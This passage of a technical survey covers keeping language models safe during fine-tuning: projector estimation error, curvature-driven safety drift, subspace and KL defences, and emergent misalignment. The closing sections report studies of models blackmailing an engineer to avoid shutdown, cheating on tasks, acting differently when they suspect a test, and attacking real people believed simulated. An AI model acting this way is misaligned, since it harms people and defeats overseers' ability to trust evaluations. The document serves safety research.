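The numerator contains the largest factor by which the error matrix Σ̂ − Σ stretches any vector. The gap is the distance from the eigenvector's true eigenvalue to the nearest other one. The original theorem has no factor of 2, but its gap is between true and estimated eigenvalues, which makes it harder to use because the estimates vary from sample to sample.

For example, suppose Σ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the estimate has 0.05 in place of each zero. The error is 0.05 and the gap is 0.99, so the angle between the true and estimated eigenvectors is at most 5.8°; the actual angle is 2.9°. If the second eigenvalue is 0.9 instead of 0.01, the same error rotates the eigenvectors by 22.5°, and the bound allows any angle. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) gives a better bound for smaller gaps when the error is unrelated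 to the structure of the true matrix.

For a group of eigenvectors, the relevant gap is between the smallest eigenvalue in the group and the largest one outside it. If a cut-off of 0.01 separates eigenvalues of 0.0101 and 0.0099, the gap is 0.0002, and an error of 0.0001 makes the bound useless. But the projector may still work, since confusing two directions with such similar eigenvalues hardly changes the leakage. For a unit weight change in the estimated null space, the average squared effect on the true inputs is at most the cut-off plus ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖, whatever the gap. With a cut-off of 0.01 and an error of 0.05, this limit is 0.06.

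The error can be very large when the sample is smaller than the number of dimensions. A thousand input vectors span at most 1,000 directions, so in a layer with 4,096 inputs, at least 3,096 directions appear to be null even if the population has no null directions. Suppose the true inputs have the same mean square in every direction. A projector built from 1,000 of them keeps about 76% of a random update's squared length. The projected update has no effect on the sample, but on new inputs it changes the layer's output as much, on average, as an unprojected update of the same size.

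Real layer inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so most false null directions should do less harm than this. A thousand prompts also supply many more than a thousand input vectors, because each token supplies one. But tokens from the same prompt are related and may cover fewer directions than the same number of independent inputs. A developer can compute the projector from half of the prompts and measure the leakage on the other half.

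### Small errors over many updates

Even a good estimate of the subspace can fail over a long run. Suppose a fixed projector should block one direction, but its estimate of that direction is off by 2°. An allowed update of length 1 can then move the weights by sin 2° ≈ 0.035 along the true protected direction. Over 1,000 such updates, the total movement along that direction is about 35 if every update moves the weights the same way, but typically about √1,000 × 0.035 ≈ 1.1 if the signs are random.

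Repeated training on one task is closer to the first case, since the gradient often points in similar directions for many steps. Edits to unrelated facts may be closer to the second, although leakage still grew steadily over 2,000 edits in BetaEdit's measurements. When the errors align, the limit on leakage depends only on the total distance the weights move. A thousand updates of length 0.001 leak at most 0.035 in total, the same bound as for one update of length 1. Limiting the total weight change therefore limits leakage, even without a better estimate of the subspace.

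Re-estimating the projector reduces leakage if the error changes with each estimate. Suppose the developer recomputes it from a new sample after every 100 updates, and each estimate is again wrong by 2° in a random direction. Each block of 100 updates leaks at most 3.5 units, and the ten blocks together typically leak about 11 units instead of 35. If the developer reuses the same prompts and the layer's inputs on them have barely changed, the new projector repeats the old error. A new projector also doesn't reverse leakage that has already happened, which requires measuring the protected outputs and correcting them. Frequent re-estimation can also take a long time, since preparing AlphaEdit's projector for one model took almost 11 hours.

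### Noise from small batches

Re-measured constraints have their own sampling problem, because a program usually checks them on a small batch. Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples that get much worse to 5%. Since a count has no useful gradient, they replace this share with a smoother average that is never lower than the share itself. For instance, a safety example counts fully if its loss has risen by 0.1 and half if it has risen by 0.05. They then change each training step as little as needed to keep the average within its limit, according to a linear estimate.

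This guarantee requires the exact average and its gradient, as Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge, but batches give only estimates. They train with batches of 10 examples. If 5% of all examples have become much worse, about 60% of such batches contain none of them, and in the rest they make up at least 10%, which is at least twice their true share.

Their remedy is to add a buffer to the measured average, so that training aims for a stricter limit. But for batches of 10, the standard deviation of the share is about 7 percentage points. A buffer that large would exceed the 5% limit, so no model could satisfy the stricter limit. Batches of 500 reduce the standard deviation to 1 point but require fifty times as many safety examples at each step. A slowly changing multiplier is less sensitive to this noise because it combines the violations from many batches.

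### Changed inputs and chosen inputs

All these bounds assume that the sample comes from the distribution on which the model will be used. Calafiore and Campi point out that the same probability is used to draw the samples and to define the violation rate. Suppose 6 of 300 test requests are in German, and the model passes every test. Six successes alone are compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 39% of German requests. If 30% of users' requests are in German, those requests alone could raise the overall failure rate to about 12%.

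If no kind of request becomes more than w times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate rises by a factor of at most w. In this example w is 15, so a bound of 1% becomes 15%. Developers who cannot foresee how customers will use the model cannot choose w, so they have no bound.

An attacker deliberately changes the distribution of inputs. If a model fails on 1% of random requests, someone sending such requests has a 63% chance of seeing a failure within 100 attempts, and an attacker who learns from each reply will often need fewer. Limits on individual inputs do not solve this problem when the developer checks them on samples, because the guarantee still allows the limits to fail on a small share of inputs, and the attacker looks for those inputs.

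Chamon and Ribeiro draw the samples from an attack. They trained an image classifier that was right on 93.5% of test images, but an attack that changed each image slightly reduced its accuracy to zero. They then trained classifiers while limiting the loss on images altered by a weaker version of the attack, which used 5 optimization steps instead of 50. These classifiers were more resistant to the full attack but less accurate on ordinary images. The statistical guarantee covers only the weaker attack that supplied the samples. Resistance to the full attack is an experimental result, and a different kind of attack could still succeed.

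### Sampled constraints that conflict

A sample can also contain constraints that no model can satisfy together. For example, two annotators may label nearly identical prompts differently, so that one example requires a refusal and the other an answer. Alternating projections then cycle between the constraint sets, and multipliers can keep growing until the new task has almost no influence on training.

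If the developer wanted a limit to hold for every possible prompt, a conflict among the sampled constraints proves that this is impossible, because the sampled prompts are among those prompts. If the limit applies to an average, the sample may be unrepresentative, and more data may resolve the conflict. Rahimi and colleagues prove that it eventually will if some solution satisfies the true limits with a margin. Developers can also discard a few conflicting constraints and count them as violations. *Scen-Opt* describes earlier work that extends the scenario bounds to this case.

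### Margins and held-out tests

The simplest protection against sampling error is a margin. For a loss between 0 and 1, the true average is below

sample average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, if the model did not learn from the sample. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5%, the measured rate must therefore be at most 1.1%. With 300 examples the term is 0.071, and even a perfect score would not be enough, although the exact calculation for yes-or-no tests bounds the rate at 1%. The choice of formula matters most when failures are rare.

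A margin also makes the new task harder to learn. In the earlier two-parameter problem, tightening the limit on the old loss from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the lowest possible new loss from 0.405 to 0.432. The multiplier predicts most of this increase (2.25 × 0.01 = 0.0225).

Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues described in 2019, combine a margin with held-out data. They divide the data into two parts and use the first to find a candidate model that seems likely to pass a safety test. They use the second to calculate an upper confidence bound on how much the candidate violates the constraint. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The guarantee holds for any training method and any model, including a neural network with billions of parameters, because the second part of the data played no role in training.

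Learn Then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses among several versions of a model, such as those trained with different penalty coefficients. For each version, it calculates the probability of getting the observed result or a better one if the true failure rate were at the limit. It accepts the versions for which this probability is small enough after a correction for the number of versions. Suppose the limit is 5%, the developer has 1,000 held-out tests, and the permitted chance of accepting any version that exceeds the limit is also 5%. If there is only one version, it can fail up to 38 tests and still be accepted. With 100 versions, the simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error by 100, and each version can fail at most 28.

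Held-out tests become less reliable if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* studies such a procedure, which alternates between computing a solution from one set of samples and testing it on another. Computing each solution from more samples reduces the expected number of repetitions. Each attempt needs new tests, because the developer may have adjusted the model to the old ones. Even with new tests, every attempt is another chance for a bad model to pass by luck. One solution is to allow a 2.5% chance of this error on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Showing a failure rate below 1% then takes 368 tests without a failure on the first attempt and about 69 more on each later one.

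### Choosing samples for coverage

A random sample contains few examples of rare requests, so developers often select examples deliberately. In SPARD's experiments, relevant and varied safe examples protected the model better than random ones. But a deliberately chosen set does not represent users' requests, so a failure rate measured on it does not bound the rate in deployment. The developer can avoid this problem by training on the selected examples and testing on a separate random sample.

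Testing each category of request separately gives a statistical guarantee for every category tested. With ten categories, showing with 95% overall confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in every one takes 528 tests per category, or 5,280 in total, with no failures. The guarantee no longer depends on how common each category is, so it would have covered the German requests in the earlier example. It still assumes that the tests within each category resemble what users will send, and it does not cover categories the developer did not think of.

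## When a fixed linear constraint stops describing the behaviour

More samples can correct a badly estimated subspace, but they cannot help if the true subspace changes as the parameters move. A fixed projector describes the old behaviour at the starting parameters, which training then changes. The projector can also be unsuitable from the start if the directions that affect a safety behaviour affect much else.

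### How curvature can pull training off course

Suppose a safety behaviour depends on d directions in a model with n parameters. A random update has only about d/n of its squared length in those directions, so ordinary fine-tuning ought to be nearly harmless. Springer and colleagues explain why it often isn't with what they call the alignment instability condition. Let g be the gradient of the new loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Let F be the Fisher matrix for the safety behaviour and P the projector onto its d leading eigenvectors. The condition has three parts:

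- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the d leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most ε.
- **Initial orthogonality:** ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so training starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ. The gradient turns as training proceeds, and part of the turn is towards the sensitive directions.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the parameters move by roughly −tg + (t²/2)Hg. The first term has almost no sensitive component, but the second does. With the largest eigenvalue of F scaled to 1, the theorem states that

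‖F^(1/2)P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³),

where θ* is the starting point. Half the square of the left-hand side approximates the rise in the old loss, which should therefore grow in proportion to γ²t⁴.

For example, if γ = 1, ε = 0.01, and we ignore the t³ term, the bound is zero at t = 0.02. Doubling the time from 0.04 to 0.08 multiplies the predicted loss by 36, and doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the loss by about 18. The factor approaches 16 as the ε term becomes negligible. Safety could therefore seem stable for a while and then decline quickly.

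The mechanism appears in a model with two parameters, x and y, where the old loss is ½x² and the new loss is −y − xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient of the new loss is (0, −1), so training at first changes only y. As y grows, raising x also lowers the new loss through the −xy term, so training raises x too. By time t = 0.2, x has reached 0.020 and the old loss is 0.0002. By t = 0.4, x is 0.081 and the old loss is 0.0033, about 16 times higher.

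However, the three conditions alone do not imply the t⁴ law. Suppose the protected output is x − y²/2 instead of x, and the old loss is half the square of that output. The Fisher matrix at the start is the same, so all three conditions still hold, but the valley in the old loss curves and training happens to follow it. The old loss then grows as t⁸ and is only 0.000005 at t = 0.4. The proof does not exclude this case because it subtracts a remainder of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If the valley curves the other way, the old loss at t = 0.4 is about four times higher than in the straight valley.

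### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on seven datasets and rated the harmfulness of their replies from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all parameters | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
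| 100 arithmetic problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Reckless financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Poor medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They call the damage unavoidable, but with LoRA, training on summaries or arithmetic left LLaMA no more harmful than before.

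To predict the damage, they calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from a compressed form of the total weight change Δθ and the original Fisher matrix. When they trained all the parameters, the score was much lower for the three ordinary datasets than for the others, except the selected instructions, which it did not clearly distinguish from ordinary data. A low score did not guarantee safety either, since Qwen's harmfulness still reached 3.42 after arithmetic training.

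Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. This failure matters because many developers and most of the defences described earlier use LoRA.

The experiments did not test the theory's claims about movement over time. They did not track harmfulness during training or measure the curvature coupling γ, because Springer and colleagues consider the necessary second derivatives to require too much computation. However, γ depends only on the product Hg, which a developer can approximate by comparing two gradients taken a short step apart. The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is also limited. It comes from 100 safe completions, and if each supplies one gradient, the estimated matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

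### What a fixed projector leaves unprotected

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projection protects a model only temporarily, because curvature bends training back towards the sensitive directions. But their theorem describes ordinary, unprojected gradient flow. If a fixed projector removes the sensitive component from every step, the weights cannot move within the protected subspace, whatever the curvature of the new loss. In the straight-valley example, x stays at 0 and so does the old loss. Damage can still occur because the sensitive subspace rotates, because the projector neglects some directions, or because of higher-order terms.

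In the curved valley, the sensitive direction rotates. The protected output is x − y²/2, so the sensitive direction at (0, y) is (1, −y), which has turned by 22° at y = 0.4. The fixed projector still holds x at 0, so the output has changed by 0.08 and the old loss is 0.0032. This loss grows as the fourth power of the distance travelled. Training without the projector did far better because it was free to follow the valley. Thus t⁴ growth can occur under a fixed projector, though for a different reason from the one in the theorem.

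In an appendix, the paper uses the Davis–Kahan theorem to prove an upper bound on how far the sensitive subspace can rotate for a given change in the parameters. It concludes that rotation would not cancel the drift in ordinary training if γ is larger than a constant ρ that reflects the rotation. This does not show that the subspace rotates far enough in a real model to make a fixed projector fail, and the experiments did not measure rotation.

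Neglected directions are those whose eigenvalues are too small for the projector to include. The theory assumes these eigenvalues sum to nearly zero. But moving 10 units along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001 still raises the old loss by 0.05.

Measurements within a subspace can also fail to detect the damage. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned WildGuard, a model that checks whether requests are harmful, on 2,000 ordinary instructions. In a test of only 20 harmful prompts, its refusals fell from seven (35%) to one (5%). Yet its internal states separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than before, and moved less within the measured safety subspace than those of the two other models tested. Hossain and colleagues attribute the change to the later computation that turns these states into a decision.

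Higher-order terms describe effects that are absent at the starting point. Suppose the model has a second protected output, equal to y². Its slope is zero at y = 0, so it contributes nothing to even an exact Fisher matrix there. At y = 0.4 this output has changed by 0.16 and adds 0.013 to the old loss. Such effects fall in the theorem's remainder, and CrispEdit's curvature constraint, accurate only to second order, does not exclude them either. Restricting updates to the exact null space of every layer's inputs would exclude them, but only for the listed inputs.

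### Are there separate directions for safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the directions that defences protect are specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they built candidate subspaces from the leading singular vectors of two weight differences, one between the base and aligned models and the other produced by training the base model only on safe answers. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular vectors of the same weight difference and the leading singular vectors of a random matrix.

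In the parallel test, they fine-tuned each model on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the weight change inside the subspace. The subspace kept the same share of both changes, and this share grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for the controls. The leading directions had more effect than random ones, but they strengthened both mathematical ability and harmfulness. The advantage was sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B's harmfulness was 3.66 out of 5, against 3.55 and 3.56 for the controls.

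The orthogonal test removed the part inside the subspace instead. The training data were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and a useful safety subspace would have let the researchers reduce harmfulness while preserving mathematical accuracy. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together as the researchers removed more directions. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

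Keeping only the part of the update inside the subspace, as Safe LoRA does, worked no better on the mixed data. The full update raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. With only the leading half of the directions, accuracy was 75% and harmfulness 1.60, so the model lost most of the accuracy gain but kept almost half of the added harmfulness. A random subspace of the same size gave the same accuracy and a lower harmfulness of 1.48.

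Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the dominant directions of different updates. In the aligned models, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematics training. If safety had its own directions, the largest overlap should have been with the reverse of alignment training. Similarly, in the models' activations, two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics prompts.

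They conclude that safety is not linearly separable in these models, but the activation test doesn't support a claim that strong. The test compares the directions in which activations are largest, so it can miss a smaller component that distinguishes the prompts. Suppose harmful prompts produce the states (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both sets have the same dominant direction, so the measured overlap is complete, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates them. This would explain how Cao and colleagues' simple classifier could still recognize harmful requests in models that had stopped refusing them.

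The results are also compatible with the success of some subspace defences. Zhang and colleagues' GuardSpace preserves a layer's outputs on harmful prompts. It needs enough other directions for the new task, but the directions it protects don't have to affect only safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that 20 directions taken from a safety gradient were enough to restore safety after harmful fine-tuning, without loss of utility. A few directions can be enough to restore refusals even if they also affect other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues' findings therefore count most strongly against methods that use weight differences to sort an update into safe and unsafe parts.

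*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning overlap in the original parameters, and rewrites the weights in a form intended to separate the two.

### Constraining weights and activations together

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* argues that constraining either weights or activations alone is insufficient. If a layer turns its input h into f(Wh), a small change in both W and h changes the output by approximately

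f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A weight constraint limits the second term, but the first can still grow if other layers change the input h. An activation constraint keeps h steady on a list of prompts but leaves the weights free to change the output on others.

The argument against weight constraints applies only when they leave some weights free or allow some kinds of change, because activations cannot change if no weight in the model does. The approximation omits the term ΔWΔh, which can be the largest term when a projector sets ΔWh₀ to zero. Suppose W₀ = (2, 1), h₀ = (1, 0) and ΔW = (0, 5), and f leaves its input unchanged. If earlier layers shift h to (1, 0.2), the output rises from 2 to 3.2, but the approximation predicts only 2.2.

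The paper's method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), projects updates to the feed-forward output matrices into the null space of their inputs on harmful prompts. During training, it also penalizes changes in 100 refusal-linked features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a small number of active features. After fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks, the average harmful score of four models was between 9.8% and 24.2%, compared with 42.2% to 66.0% without a defence. Average accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as without a defence or slightly higher.

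A separate experiment tested each constraint alone. The table shows the mean harmful score across the three tasks, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages do not match them.

| Model | No defence | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
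| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The weight constraint alone accounted for most of the improvement on every model. Combining the constraints helped further on three models, by at most 7 points, but on Mistral the weight constraint alone was safer. Undefended Llama-3-8B's score differed by more than 7 points between the main experiment (66.0%) and this one (52.2%), so the evidence that a developer needs both constraints is modest.

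### Following the behaviour as it changes

Recomputing the projector during training reduces the damage from rotation. In the curved valley, if the developer recomputes the sensitive direction each time y rises by 0.1, the protected output has changed by 0.02 instead of 0.08 at y = 0.4, and the old loss is 0.0002 instead of 0.0032. More frequent updates would reduce the loss further.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law and programming in turn. They used a Fisher matrix to find a safety subspace, kept most of each update out of it, and after each domain merged it with a newly estimated one. The method also penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety examples, and retrains the model on those examples if refusals fall too far. The safety score, which combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, started at 91.4. After all three domains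 it was 43.6 without protection, 80.1 with the original subspace throughout, and 85.2 when the subspace was updated. The original subspace evidently remained useful. The further gain from updating it is consistent with rotation, although the later estimates may also have added directions that the first one missed.

Updating the projector did not stop the decline. In a longer run with two more domains, safety continued to fall by about 2 points per domain and ended at 81.6.

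When Sun and colleagues protected general abilities during safety training, more frequent updates helped Qwen2.5-7B keep its factual knowledge. It scored 3.49% on short factual questions with updates every 2 steps and 2.91% with updates every 10. Instruction-following showed no such trend, scoring 59.9% with updates every 2 steps, 63.4% with updates every 5 and 60.8% with none, so the best update frequency depends on the ability.

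Smaller steps reduce the damage if the developer recomputes the constraint at each step, but with a fixed projector, only a shorter total distance does. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* tested several learning rates over five epochs (passes through the data). As the rate rose to 0.0001, the harmful score increased from 35% to 68% with CWAC and from 53% to 80% without a defence. Because the number of epochs was fixed, a lower rate probably also meant a shorter total distance, so the test does not separate the effect of step size from that of distance.

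Another option is to keep the subspace fixed but measure movement within it throughout training. Hossain and colleagues penalize changes in a model's activations on safety prompts. They weight each direction separately, re-estimate the weights every 50 steps, and strengthen the penalty when the task and safety gradients conflict. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate of another screening model, Granite Guardian, from 85% to zero, while fine-tuning with this penalty reduced it to 75%. This test also used only 20 harmful prompts.

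A developer can also repair the model after fine-tuning, using the curvature at the point where training ended. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, compared each model's loss on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of losses had a correlation between 0.85 and 0.99, which they interpret as a sign that the safety mechanisms survive. But a change that shifts the loss equally on every example doesn't affect the correlation, so it could be this high even if the models no longer refused.

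Their method raises the loss on harmful examples while trying to keep the task loss within 0.1 of its value after fine-tuning. It changes the parameters by approximately

Δθ = H_task⁻¹ ∇L_harm,

where H_task is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The inverse shortens movement along directions in which the task loss curves steeply. For example, if H_task has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the gradient of the harmful loss is (1, 1), the update is (0.01, 1). For the same rise in the harmful loss, a plain gradient step would raise the task loss about 25 times as much, if we consider only curvature.

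On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair reduced harmful replies from 25.5% to 3.0%, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA and 1.4% for the original model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced harmful replies from 24.7% to 1.5%, but the task loss on test data rose from 1.2 to 1.4. The program limits the size of its steps but does not strictly enforce the 0.1 tolerance.

The repair was less effective against an attack that starts the model's reply with words other than a refusal. This attack succeeded 63.0% of the time on the repaired Llama model, compared with 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% on the original model. Bach and colleagues warn that small updates of this kind may fail when two objectives depend on many of the same parameters.

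## What a preserved constraint shows about alignment

Suppose a constraint has held throughout training, and a fine-tuned model still refuses the harmful requests on the developer's list. The developer also wants the model to behave well in situations the list doesn't cover. Researchers have trained models on one set of examples and tested them on others, with mixed results.

### Different models with the same answers

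A constraint set usually contains many parameter settings. Two of them can give the same answers on every protected input but different answers on others, because the models differ in disposition, their general tendency to act in certain ways. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a description of how the model should behave, before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the earlier documents. If both models fit the fine-tuning examples equally well, a constraint on those examples does not distinguish between them.

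### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A constraint on compliance with harmful requests would miss such a reply, because the question was harmless.

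*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites one explanation for emergent misalignment, from Soligo and colleagues, that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller parameter change than becoming misaligned on one subject. If so, a method that looks for the nearest parameter setting that fits the new data will tend to find a broadly misaligned model unless a constraint excludes it.

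Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. They then asked the model eight general questions in three formats each, and GPT-4o-mini rated every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They compared five kinds of defence:

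- a KL penalty towards the original model, calculated on the fine-tuning examples
- a penalty on changes in the model's hidden states
- a persona vector, which adds a direction associated with an "evil" character to the hidden states during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is evil and malicious and omits this instruction afterwards
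- general instruction data mixed into the training set, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data

They chose the general data either at random or by comparing losses. The comparison favours answers to which deliberately misaligned models assign a much lower probability than an aligned model does. If an answer has a loss of 1.5 for the misaligned models and 0.5 for the aligned one, its score is about (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2. They also removed refusals from the selected data, because these made replies to general questions less coherent.

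The first three columns of the table are averages over the four subjects. Misaligned replies on the trained subject show how well the model learned from its training data, so a defence that lowers this number also blocks learning. The last column shows accuracy on algebra problems with the operators' meanings swapped.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions | Algebra with swapped operators |
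|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Hidden-state penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 29.4% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| General data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| General data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment, but the model learned nothing about the swapped operators. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, a task that added to its existing knowledge without contradicting it. Accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. The persona vector had a different drawback. In a reinforcement learning test on arithmetic with a smaller model, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the vector at the same strength,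 accuracy fell to 38.3%.

Mixing in general data did not impair learning to a similar degree. Selecting that data carefully mainly made the replies more coherent, since random data had already removed most of the misalignment. Each score in the table comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.0% means little.

A model can also satisfy a KL penalty and still tend to become misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the protection is fragile, because a little training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread.

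*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead mixes self-reports, in which the model describes itself, into the training data. These generally worked better than benign instruction data or inoculation prompting, though at the highest proportion they increased the number of training examples by 50%. Self-reports and inoculation improved largely different measures of misalignment, so a developer who tracked only one measure could misjudge either defence.

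### Alignment training that fits only its examples

Training that aims directly at good behaviour can also have narrow effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model with access to tools can reach its goal by acting badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

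Training helped much more when the assistant in the examples also explained the ethics of its choice. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The quality of its answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

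Training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which were unlike the training data, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have met a limit on the blackmail rate. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

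Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that training against measured failures can carry over to new settings. AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, such as deception and flattery, and refined the methods against several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may explain why these methods carried over better than training on one type of dilemma, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

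### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test can satisfy a constraint in every test and still break it in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits, which inspected the model's internal states. The audits linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

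*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured the effect directly. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. If a developer had set a limit of 10%, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the line and failed without it. Repeating the test with the same prompt would not reveal the difference. Peralice calls the result tentative, and it covers only one change to the prompt because such measurements are expensive.

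The difference between the two rates could be a constraint, but only alongside a limit on the rates themselves. Fable 5.1's rates differed by just 4 points because it cheated more than half the time in both conditions.

Reading what a model writes is not enough to rule out test awareness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated internal states into text and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so written reasoning may also become less informative.

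Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

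### Preserved mistakes

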